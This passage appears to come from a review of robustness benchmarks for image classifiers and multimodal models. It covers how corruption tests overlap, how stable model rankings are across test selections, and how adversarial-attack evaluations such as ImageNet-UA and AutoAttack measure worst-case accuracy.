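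Whether two corruptions overlap can also depend on how the classifiers being compared differ. They may differ in training data, as when some are trained on noise, or in network design. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested every distinct design in a large published collection on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. All the networks had trained on the same data, altered only by flipping and cropping. Their rankings under different corruptions were mostly uncorrelated. A developer choosing among designs may therefore need tests that would be redundant for someone choosing among ways to alter the training images.

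The severity of a corruption can also matter. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven levels of contrast change to ImageNet photographs and found that the ranking of classifiers can change from one level to the next. A single overlap score for a pair of corruptions can't show this.

Some newer evidence on whether artificial corruptions predict real conditions comes from a related task, segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared segmentation networks' results under the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions with their results on real photographs taken in snow, fog, rain and darkness. The average over all fifteen correlated at 0.759 with performance in the real conditions, close to Laugros and colleagues' figures for classifiers.

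Single corruptions were less dependable. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, with a correlation of 0.867, but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, at 0.349. Artificial frost was a much better predictor for real fog, at 0.680. A corruption's name is therefore weak evidence of what it tests. Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that testers need not photograph real bad weather is too strong for anyone who needs to know about one condition, such as fog. Even the correlation of 0.759 accounts for only 58% of the variation between networks.

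Laugros and colleagues also worked before most researchers used networks trained on web images. Those images already include many noisy and blurred pictures, so training such a network further on noise may add little. The denominators in the overlap formula would then be small, which would make the scores unreliable. Nobody appears to have repeated the forty-corruption analysis with such networks.

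### Measuring repetition from existing scores

Recent work mostly avoids training new networks and looks for repetition in tables of scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, define the redundancy of a test $X_i$ in a benchmark of $m$ tests as its average rank correlation with the others:

$$\rho(X_i) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{corr}(R_i,R_j)$$

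Here $R_i$ is the ranking of models on test $i$. Zhang and colleagues applied this to MMBench, a benchmark that divides questions about images into many skills. Among the 50 best multimodal models, tests of image emotion and social relations gave very similar rankings, while celebrity recognition ranked the models differently. Among the 50 weakest, most pairs of skills correlated above 0.6. Zhang and colleagues think that weak models improve at everything together, whereas strong ones have distinct strengths. A benchmark that looks repetitive can therefore look varied a few years later, once models have improved.

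In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) used scores from 51 models to compare 12 benchmarks of spatial vision tasks, such as judging depth or pointing to a free spot on a table. The average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.487, but two pairs were close to duplicates, with correlations of 0.876 and 0.860. Merging each of these two pairs into a single test moved 22 of the models by three or more places in the overall ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places because it was relatively weak at pointing, which one of the pairs tested and the original average had counted twice.

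When Navasardyan and Davtyan removed the part that general ability could explain, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.487 to 0.250, so about half of the shared variation had nothing to do with spatial vision. Correlations between raw accuracies are a poor measure of whether two tests measure the same thing, because a good model tends to do well on both. Laugros and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring the accuracy lost rather than accuracy itself.

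To build a shorter list, Navasardyan and Davtyan add benchmarks one at a time. Each candidate's value is its spread of scores multiplied by the share of its variation that the benchmarks already chosen can't predict. Where2Place, a pointing test, has the second-widest spread of the twelve, at 0.265. But its correlation with the other pointing test is 0.86, which implies that about 74% of its variation is predictable once that test has been chosen. Its value then falls to roughly 0.07, and the method passed over it three times. The first four benchmarks chosen had 78.5% of the total value of all twelve.

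This method needs only a table of scores, so a tester could use it on corruptions with almost no extra work. However, it measures spread relative to the average score, which favours hard tests. Two of the twelve benchmarks have nearly the same spread in points, 8.0 and 8.5, but the harder one counts for almost twice as much. Noise can also make a test look unique, because if models guessed at random on it, no other test could predict the results. Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge this, and some of their benchmarks are small. Where2Place, for example, has only 100 questions.

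### Counting independent tests

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise a whole benchmark with one number, its effective dimensionality. They break the differences between models down into independent patterns, work out the share $\lambda_i$ of the variation that each pattern accounts for, and calculate

$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimensionality is 3 when three patterns have equal shares, but only 1.5 when the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. Sha and Zhao applied this measure to 22 benchmarks, mostly for language and programming. One was divided into 20 categories but had an effective dimensionality of 1.5, while another with a single label, practical coding, had 29. The designers' categories could therefore overstate or understate how varied a benchmark was. The measure is an upper bound, because chance differences also look like independent patterns.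 In the coding benchmark, only eight or nine of the 29 stood out from chance.

When every test has the same spread of scores, the formula depends only on the correlations between tests. For $K$ tests, with $r_{ij}$ the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ and each $r_{ii}$ equal to 1, it becomes

$$\text{ED} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}^2}$$

We can use this to estimate how many independent tests the selections of Laugros and colleagues contained. For the table, we assume a correlation of 0.67 for every pair of corruptions in the same group and 0.10 for every other pair.

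| Selection | Corruptions | Effective number | Mean correlation with natural shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 from each of 2 groups | 6 | 3.1 | 0.668 |
| 2 from each of 3 groups | 6 | 4.0 | 0.694 |
| 1 from each of 6 groups | 6 | 5.7 | 0.716 |
| 3 from each of 4 groups | 12 | 6.0 | 0.720 |
| 2 from each of 6 groups | 12 | 7.7 | 0.740 |
| 3 from each of 6 groups | 18 | 8.8 | 0.748 |

The two right-hand columns rise together, and the effective number, unlike the plain count, explains why twelve corruptions from four groups are hardly better than six from six groups. The match isn't perfect, since the lopsided selection with seven corruptions from one group has an effective number of 4.5 but reached only 0.680. Real pairs also vary around the two averages, which makes the true effective numbers somewhat lower.

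Developers have begun to consider redundancy when they choose benchmarks. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report on a new AI model, describes a set of benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.349, compared with 0.376 for random choices and 0.409 for a set chosen only by popularity, which contained every family of near-duplicates. But the chosen set includes four benchmarks that fell below the report's own quality standard, because without them the results could not be compared with other people's.

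*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) has the largest recent table of scores for image classifiers, covering 326 ImageNet classifiers and nine qualities. Three of these qualities were robustness to attacks, to the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to other kinds of image such as sketches and silhouettes. Robustness to attacks had no statistically significant correlation with either of the other two. With 326 classifiers, even a correlation of about 0.11 would normally have been significant, so any overall link must be very weak. Some earlier studies, which tested fewer and older models, had reported a correlation.

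Comparisons of matched networks also suggest that robustness to attacks differs from robustness to corruption. In eleven pairs, training against attacks raised the share of accuracy that survived an attack from 12% to 52%, while the share that survived corruption fell from 66% to 62%. Adding an attack to a list of corruptions therefore makes a benchmark more varied than adding another blur would. In their overall score, Hesse and colleagues give each of the three kinds of robustness a third of the weight of a quality such as accuracy, so that robustness doesn't dominate. But their own correlations show that robustness to attacks is largely a separate quality.

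## How much does the verdict change with a different selection?

A developer comparing two training methods wants to know whether the one that scores better on ImageNet-C would also score better on another list of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested this by rescoring seven training methods on their ten dissimilar corruptions.

All seven methods train on altered images, a technique called data augmentation. Developers usually leave the exact test corruptions out of the training images, but Mintun and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because it still allows very similar corruptions.

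### Measuring how alike two image changes are

Comparing images pixel by pixel is no use here, since two patterns of random noise differ almost everywhere and still look the same. Mintun and colleagues instead compare what the changes do to a network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the answer. They take a network with ordinary training, run it on a clean image $x$ and on the altered image $t(x)$, subtract one set of features from the other, and average over many images:

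$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each photograph and leaves the typical effect of the change $t$. Two changes are alike if the distance between their effects is small.

An augmentation method produces many different changes, and a network evidently needs only a few examples of a corruption to cope with it. Comparing the method's average effect with the corruption's therefore doesn't reliably predict the network's error on that corruption. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered stray pixels), then tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy training images, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost no noisy images were left.

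They therefore measure the distance from the corruption to the nearest training change, which they call the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

$A$ is a random sample of the changes the method makes to training images, and the expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. If a method makes three changes, at distances 9, 7 and 1 from motion blur, its minimal sample distance is 1.

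To test the measure, they trained networks on small CIFAR-10 images altered with 512 combinations of nine basic changes. Combinations closer to a corruption usually gave lower error on it. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 standard corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise, but was only 0.27 for brightness and 0.33 for JPEG compression.

A classifier can score higher on ImageNet-C without becoming more robust in general. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, resembles both the benchmark's noise corruptions and its frosted-glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so acts more like noise than like blur. Training with Patch Gaussian therefore helps with several ImageNet-C corruptions, but this gives no reason to expect improvement on corruptions that look nothing like noise.

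### Ten corruptions unlike ImageNet-C

To build the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, Mintun and colleagues adapted 30 corruptions from image filters and noise generators they found online, and gave each ten strengths. They sampled 100,000 possible benchmarks of ten corruptions, all with an average error for an ordinary ResNet-50 within one percentage point of ImageNet-C's. Without this limit, the search would probably have picked the most destructive corruptions, because heavier distortion also moves an image further in feature space.

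For every candidate benchmark, they measured how far each new corruption lay from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each one added to the distance, and kept the top ten. They chose this procedure before seeing how any augmentation method performed, so they could not have picked corruptions to make particular methods look bad.

The table gives average error rates, and the last two columns show how many points each method gained over ordinary training.

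| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| SIN+IN | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
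| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method did worse on the new corruptions, though all still beat ordinary training. Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AutoAugment kept almost two thirds. As a result, Patch Gaussian went from 5.7 points ahead of AutoAugment to 0.9 points behind.

The overall ranking changed less than this reversal might suggest. Four of the 21 pairs of methods switched places, and two of those pairs were nearly tied on one of the benchmarks. The other two reversals were clear, and both involved Patch Gaussian. DeepAugment combined with AugMix came first by a wide margin on both benchmarks, so a developer choosing the best of the seven methods would have picked it either way.

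Small changes to the new list matter too. Without the blue-noise sample and the checkerboard, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, against 57.4% for ordinary training, so both methods would lose almost all of their gains. AugMix would still be about three points better than ordinary training.

AutoAugment does better than Patch Gaussian on five of the ten new corruptions and worse on the other five. Based on the published error rates, AutoAugment would stay ahead overall if any one corruption were dropped, but Patch Gaussian would lead in 6 of the 45 ways of dropping two. If the benchmark had contained only five of the ten, Patch Gaussian would have won in 66 of the 252 possible selections, or about a quarter.

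### Were the new corruptions simply harder?

To check whether the new list was harder for every robust network, Mintun and colleagues tested five whose robustness comes mainly from better designs or more training data. Three did 2.3 to 3.4 points better on the new list, one was almost unchanged, and one did 1.1 points worse. The networks differed in several ways at once, but the results are evidence that the new corruptions were not harder in general.

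SIN+IN fits the explanation less well. Its training photographs, repainted in the style of artworks, don't obviously resemble any of the corruptions, yet it lost two thirds of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mainly helps with fine-grained corruptions, which are rarer in the new list. Similarity between training changes and test corruptions therefore probably explains only part of why gains shrink.

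Another of their experiments supports training on a wide range of changes. They limited AugMix to a fixed set of its random changes and tested it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. About 1,000 random changes worked as well as the millions it normally produces. Choosing the changes closest to the test corruptions reduced the error by only about one point, while choosing the most distant ones raised it by about five. A developer can therefore include other kinds of change with little increase in error, as long as some useful ones remain.

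### Holding out a test set of corruptions

Mintun and colleagues propose treating robustness to corruption as a second learning problem, alongside labelling images. The changes made to training images are the training data for this problem, and the corruptions are the test data. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has fifteen corruptions and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic changes. The usual practice with so few examples is to use separate sets for tuning and for the final test.

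They would apply this rule to corruptions, using one group for tuning and a dissimilar group for testing, both on the ImageNet validation photographs. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied for tuning are unsuitable because they resemble the fifteen in the test. Gaussian blur, for example, is much like defocus blur.

A held-out set shows whether a gain extends beyond the corruptions a developer had in mind, as long as developers don't tune on it. But it is still a selection of ten corruptions, and a different ten could reverse a close comparison such as AutoAugment against Patch Gaussian.

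### Do artificial corruptions predict natural shifts?

Switching from artificial corruptions to real photographs is a bigger change, and two large studies from 2020 reached different conclusions about it. Taori and colleagues measured robustness after adjusting for ordinary accuracy. Among classifiers with special training or extra data, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set. The correlation for robustness to attacks was −0.05.

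Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to the natural shifts better than average robustness across all 38 corruptions tested. But training networks on brightened or blurred images did not make them much more robust to the natural shifts.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced new test sets covering changes in image style, location and camera operation. They concluded that larger models and artificial augmentation can improve robustness to real shifts, "contrary to claims in prior work". Networks ranked in much the same order on real blurry photographs as on artificially blurred ones. Augmentation helped with artistic renditions but not with photographs from different places.

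The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also examined the renditions and found that DeepAugment with AugMix scored 11.2 points higher than its ordinary accuracy predicted, and that one network trained against attacks scored 22.7 points higher than predicted. Their low correlation of 0.24 is for ImageNet-V2, where ordinary accuracy predicts the results of standard classifiers almost perfectly, leaving very little for robustness to corruptions to explain.

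Laugros and colleagues, who did not first remove what ordinary accuracy predicts, found a much higher correlation for the same test set.

Another explanation for the disagreement, from Mintun and colleagues, is that robustness carries over from an artificial change to a real one when the two are perceptually similar. The two studies used different corruptions and different photographs, so the corruptions may have been closer to the real changes in one study than in the other. Artificial blur closely resembles real blur, but no corruption turns a shopfront in one country into a shopfront in another.

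Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on real photographs, but Agnihotri and colleagues' results for street scenes offer a partial check. They suggest that artificial frost, a translucent picture of frost laid over the image, may have been a fairly good guide to real fog because networks represent the two similarly. Brightening a picture was a poor guide to performance at night, with a correlation of 0.270. Artificial snow was a good guide to real snow, even though the two look different to a person. If similarity is the explanation, it must be similarity in a network's features, which Agnihotri and colleagues did not measure.

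### How stable are rankings?

*The Benchmark Lottery* examined how often the winner changes when researchers use only some of a benchmark's tasks. It ranked more than 55 models on every subset of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE. The 70 ways of choosing four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. Many of these models were variations on one basic design, so the differences between them may have been small, which would make changes at the top more likely.

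The results for images were similar. In VTAB, the ranking of 32 models on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, which means that about 80% of pairs of models were in the same order. Some tasks correlated negatively with the overall score, and the best model was not the same in all three groups of tasks.

Two networks with similar accuracy on one test can also differ widely on another. In the comparison by Ozbulak and colleagues, DINO was 0.7 points more accurate than MoCo on the ImageNet validation set, but MoCo was 5.5 points more accurate on artistic renditions and 6.9 on sketches. A third network, OBoW, came first on photographs chosen for having fooled a ResNet-50, but that result means little because all twelve networks were ResNet-50s and OBoW's accuracy was only 3.3%.

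Recent studies in other fields show how rankings become more stable as a benchmark grows. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compared ten models on 22 tasks that involve classifying brain signals. When it ranked them on five randomly chosen tasks, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.92, but the 95% interval ran from 0.67 to 0.99, depending on which tasks were included. With five tasks, typically only 2 of the 45 pairs of models differed by a statistically significant amount. With all 22 tasks, 15 pairs did, leaving two thirds of the comparisons undecided.

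Someone who wants a particular method to win can exploit this variation. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared methods for teaching programs how to act. A moderate random search found selections of tests that favoured different methods, and such a selection could be as large as a complete benchmark from earlier work. Readers therefore can't tell from a benchmark's size whether somebody picked the tests to suit a result. The risk of a misleading winner still fell as the number of tests grew.

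*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, estimates how close its ranking is to the one that an unlimited number of datasets would give. Nobody can observe that ideal ranking, so the paper compares the rankings from two separate groups of datasets. Chance affects the selection of both groups, so on average their rankings agree less with each other than either agrees with the ideal. Their agreement is therefore a cautious estimate of how reliable each ranking is.

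The same method would work for corruptions. A tester with 40 corruptions could split them at random into two lists of 20, compare how the classifiers rank on each list, and repeat the split many times. This would show how reliable a ranking based on 20 corruptions is if future corruptions resemble those 40. It would not show how the classifiers would rank on a kind of corruption missing from the 40.

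The mix of images or questions affects the verdict even when the categories stay the same. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) assembled 1,000-question sets for language models in four ways, each with a different balance of subjects. Even when the overall ranking stayed largely the same, some pairs of models could swap places, which sometimes changed the model a user would select.

The scoring rule can also change how large one classifier's lead over another looks. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, ImageNet rankings stay largely the same whether the rule considers only a classifier's first answer, considers its first five, or accepts any of several correct labels. But when experts supplied several labels for each image, newer models' gains over older ones shrank.

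### When every answer has to be right

A stricter rule can instead widen the gaps between models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent multimodal models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that change a name, a colour or the layout. Every model answered every question six times.

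Kelly and colleagues then calculated the probability that four answers drawn from those six would all be correct. If a model was right $c$ times, this is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

The score for a family of four questions is the product of the model's results on each question. If a model always answers three of the questions correctly and gets the fourth right five times out of six, its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its score for the family is 83%.

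The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, while their family scores averaged 86%. The table shows how the gaps widened.

| Model | Single try (%) | Four tries at one question (%) | Four tries at all four questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

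GPT-6.2 Astra was 6.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on single tries and 29.4 points ahead on families. But only two neighbouring pairs switched places in the ranking of 18 models. The stricter rule matters much more for deciding whether a model is dependable enough to use than for choosing between models.

For these four models, most of the fall came from requiring correct answers to all the variants. This part of the result applies most directly to ordinary image classifiers, which normally give the same answer each time they see the same image. Taori and colleagues applied a similar rule to video, scoring a classifier on the worst of about 20 neighbouring frames. A tester could also count a photograph as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every corruption in a benchmark.

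Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with symbolic ones. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its family score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks.

These failure rates probably overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question or a variant only if it had caused at least one error in a group of test models. When they cut each family from five questions to four, they removed a variant that reviewers had flagged or, if there was none, one that was easy and redundant. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the selection did not target them directly, but they may share weaknesses with the test models.

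The comparison with people is also incomplete. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without tools, less than the best models did on a single try. They saw only the original questions and answered each one once, so nobody knows how they would score on whole families.

Family scores also depend on which variants the designers happened to write. Each of the 12 best models failed on only one variant in 61% to 85% of the families where it failed at all, and different models often failed on the same one. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which received 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants together received only 11 wrong answers.

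## Can a search for the worst input replace sampling?

A tester who writes variants by hand finds a failure only if one of them happens to cause it. With an image classifier, the tester can instead search for failures with an optimiser, the kind of program most attacks use to improve a distortion step by step.

An attack of 100 steps runs the classifier on only about 100 versions of the photograph, but each step also calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the error. Suppose that one in a million permitted versions of a badger photograph gets the wrong label. A thousand random versions have about a 0.1% chance of including a mislabelled one. The 100-step attack may find one if the error rises fairly steadily along the way.

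Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues compared random search with an optimiser in the 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which first appeared in 2019. Random search used 1,000 forward passes per image and left accuracy at 74.1%, averaged over eight kinds of distortion. The optimiser lowered it to 7.2% with less computation.

They also scored several versions of ResNet-50 on random and optimised forms of the same eight distortions. One network had been trained on attacked images, with a limit on the combined size of the changes to each image.

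| Training | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) | Accuracy, random distortions (%) | Accuracy, optimised distortions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| On attacked images | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

Of the four networks, the one trained on attacked images performs worst under random distortions and best under optimised ones. A search finds the most harmful snow rather than the most likely, and therefore can't replace sampling for someone who wants to know how well a classifier works in ordinary snow.

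### When the search misses a failure

If an optimiser finds an image that the classifier mislabels, that proves the classifier can fail. If it finds none, either no such image exists or the optimiser got stuck before reaching one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case robustness, and a better search can only lower that limit.

The error can be large. When Kaufmann and colleagues first attacked Meta's DINOv2, they used a standard optimiser that could change each colour value by up to 4 of its 255 levels, and the model's accuracy was 15.3%. Stronger searches under the same limit reduced it to 0.0%. For a ResNet-50 trained on attacked images, the stronger searches lowered accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

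In the original results, raising the limit from 2 levels to 8 halved the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowered DINOv2's only from 16.7% to 14.4%. The higher limit gives an attacker far more options, so such a small drop suggests that the search was failing on DINOv2.

The gap is usually smaller for classifiers built to resist attacks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists such classifiers' accuracy under a 100-step search and under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For eleven of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. Two of these switched order, scoring 48.4% and 46.0% under the 100-step search but 42.4% and 43.1% under AutoAttack.

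AutoAttack can miss failures too. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a tester can't tell whether a high score under it reflects a strong classifier or a weak attack. They ran a large pool of attacks and recorded the smallest successful change to each image. They then chose combinations of attacks that came close to these results within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 forward and backward passes per image.

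The largest combination of attacks was tested on 13 classifiers that were not used in choosing the combinations. Under a limit on the change to each colour value, it did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of them, and the two were within one point on a 100-point scale on all 13. Under a limit on the combined size of the changes, it did at least as well on 12, and sometimes better by several points. But the standard of comparison is only the best result from one pool of attacks, so the distance to the true worst case remains unknown.

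A classifier's ranking also depends on how large the changes are allowed to be. When Scionis and colleagues varied this limit on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 classifiers moved by at least five places. They recommend scoring a classifier over the whole range of sizes, which takes little extra computation if the attack already looks for the smallest successful change.

### ImageNet-UA in 2019

Even a perfect search covers only the changes its rules allow. Most research limits an attacker to small changes in colour values, measured in one of two ways. The $L_\infty$ limit caps the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes.

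Real attackers rarely face such limits, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In one of their examples, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match try to get past software that recognises the broadcast by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Their viewers don't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Other attackers don't need to start from a given picture and can submit any image that doesn't look suspicious.

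The first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, which tests classifiers against attacks they were not trained to resist. It used six attacks, four of them new: warping, snow, fog, patterned noise, changes to a picture's compressed JPEG form, and small changes with a limit on their sum. In the snow attack, an optimiser adjusts the flakes to cause errors, and light snow adjusted this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

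Each attack has six strengths, since a classifier can seem to resist warping when it is slight and fail when it is stronger. The score for attack $A$ on classifier $M$ is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)$ is the classifier's accuracy under the attack at strength $\varepsilon_k$. $\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached by training a network against that attack. A score of 50 therefore means the classifier is half as accurate as networks trained against the attack. The overall score, mUAR, is the unweighted average over the six attacks.

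Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on attacked images and compared them on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because this training takes so much computation. Testing also takes a lot of computation. Running six attacks at six strengths, with 200 steps each, is equivalent to 21,600 forward passes per image, compared with 75 for ImageNet-C.

The results showed that a score against a single attack can be misleading. When Kang and colleagues made the $L_\infty$ attack used in training four times as strong, the network's score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while its average score against the other six fell from 42.3 to 37.5. They concluded that the network had become too specialised, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell by the same proportion, from 83.9% to 74.5%, which could by itself explain the lower average. Doubling the strength again supports their conclusion better,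 because the average then fell to 31.8, a larger drop than the loss of accuracy on unaltered images would explain.

Training with the $L_2$ limit gave a better average, 50.7. Training with both limits took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues said that their six attacks were not exhaustive.

### Eight core attacks out of nineteen

The 2023 version has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. In each, the optimiser adjusts a list of numbers $\delta$ that controls a distortion, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and a limit on the size of $\delta$ sets the strength. To keep evaluation fast, Kaufmann and colleagues score classifiers on only eight "core" attacks. They chose these because they are diverse and effective against networks of different sizes, and left the other eleven for tuning defences and fuller checks.

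The score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, is the average accuracy under the core attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of eight attacks, $f$ is the classifier and $\varepsilon_A$ is the strength chosen for attack $A$. There are three strengths, but the main results use only the middle one. The eight attacks take 740 steps per image in total, about a tenth as many as the 2019 design. The other eleven attacks would take another 600 steps, so leaving them out saves 45% of the computation.

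In a multiple-choice test, people identified 91.2% of the attacked images, compared with 95.4% of unaltered photographs. They did worst on the glitch attack, identifying 80.2% of those images.

The next table compares two large classifiers. ConvNeXt-base had trained on images attacked under an $L_\infty$ limit, and ConvNeXt-V2-large had not.

| Attack | What it does | ConvNeXt-base, attack-trained (%) | ConvNeXt-V2-large (%) |
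|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Alters the picture's compressed form | 39.0 | 0.0 |
| Elastic | Warps it | 23.8 | 39.1 |
| Wood | Overlays rings like wood grain | 47.9 | 34.4 |
| Glitch | Greys it and shifts colours in horizontal bars | 12.9 | 21.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | Overlays coloured polygons | 2.5 | 16.1 |
| Pixel | Averages colours within blocks | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| Snow | Adds snowflakes | 30.2 | 4.0 |
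| Gabor | Covers it with patterned noise | 12.8 | 23.1 |
| UA2 | Average of the eight | 22.3 | 19.2 |
| Small $L_\infty$ changes | Not part of UA2 | 58.0 | 0.0 |

The attack-trained classifier leads by 58 points under small $L_\infty$ changes, but by only 3.1 in UA2, which measures performance on the eight attacks. Robustness to small changes is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on those attacks, although the two are correlated among networks trained on attacked images.

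The 3.1-point lead depends on which attacks were selected. ConvNeXt-V2-large does better on five of the eight, and it would have led overall, by 21.9% to 20.0%, if Kaufmann and colleagues had left JPEG out of the core set. Dropping snow would also have put it narrowly ahead. The average over attacks has the same selection error as an average over corruptions, even though an optimiser makes each attack a much harder test.

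Good performance on corruptions does not carry over to these attacks either. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix ranked first on both of Mintun and colleagues' lists of corruptions, but its UA2 is only 1.8%. DINOv2 has the highest score in the published comparison, 27.7%. That figure may be too high, because the eight attacks use the same basic optimiser that led to an overestimate of DINOv2's robustness to small changes.

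### When the attacker can choose the attack

UA2 takes the worst case within each attack and then averages over attacks. The average suits a developer who doesn't know which attack to expect and considers all eight equally likely. But an attacker who can try several would use the most effective one. Against the attack-trained ConvNeXt-base, that is the kaleidoscope attack, which reduces accuracy to 2.5%. Choosing the attack separately for each image could lower accuracy further.

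*MultiRobustBench* (2023) reports average and worst-case results for 16 classifiers trained to resist attacks. It tested them against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but every classifier did worse than random guessing under the most damaging attack. This can happen because an attacker can steer a classifier towards wrong answers, whereas a random guess doesn't depend on the picture. In a position paper on resilience to attacks, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report that the best method was 3.30% accurate under its worst attack.

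Dai and colleagues doubt that one classifier can withstand every current and future kind of attack. They want developers to plan for quick updates when a new kind appears, and would judge a defence partly by how fast it recovers. Such a test still needs a list of attacks, but it measures recovery speed, which a single score before release leaves out.

Progress since then looks modest. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews attempts to defend one model against varied attacks and finds that the gains remain limited. These attempts include training on several attacks, using larger networks and combining networks.

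Some recent tests also use a narrow definition of an unseen attack. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that ADBM, a defence tuned under the $L_\infty$ limit, kept 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an $L_2$ limit and 49.6% under a limit on the sum of the changes, and that the paper's own method did better. These attacks differed from the ones used to tune ADBM only in how the size of a change to colour values is measured, so the results don't show how ADBM would cope with warping or snow.

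### Using fewer attacks

Running more attacks gives a better estimate of the worst case but takes longer. In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) judged that running eleven attacks on every image, as some benchmarks did, took too long. Their own benchmark, RoBIC, uses two fast attacks. One is a "white-box" attack, which uses the network's internal calculations, and the other is a "black-box" attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

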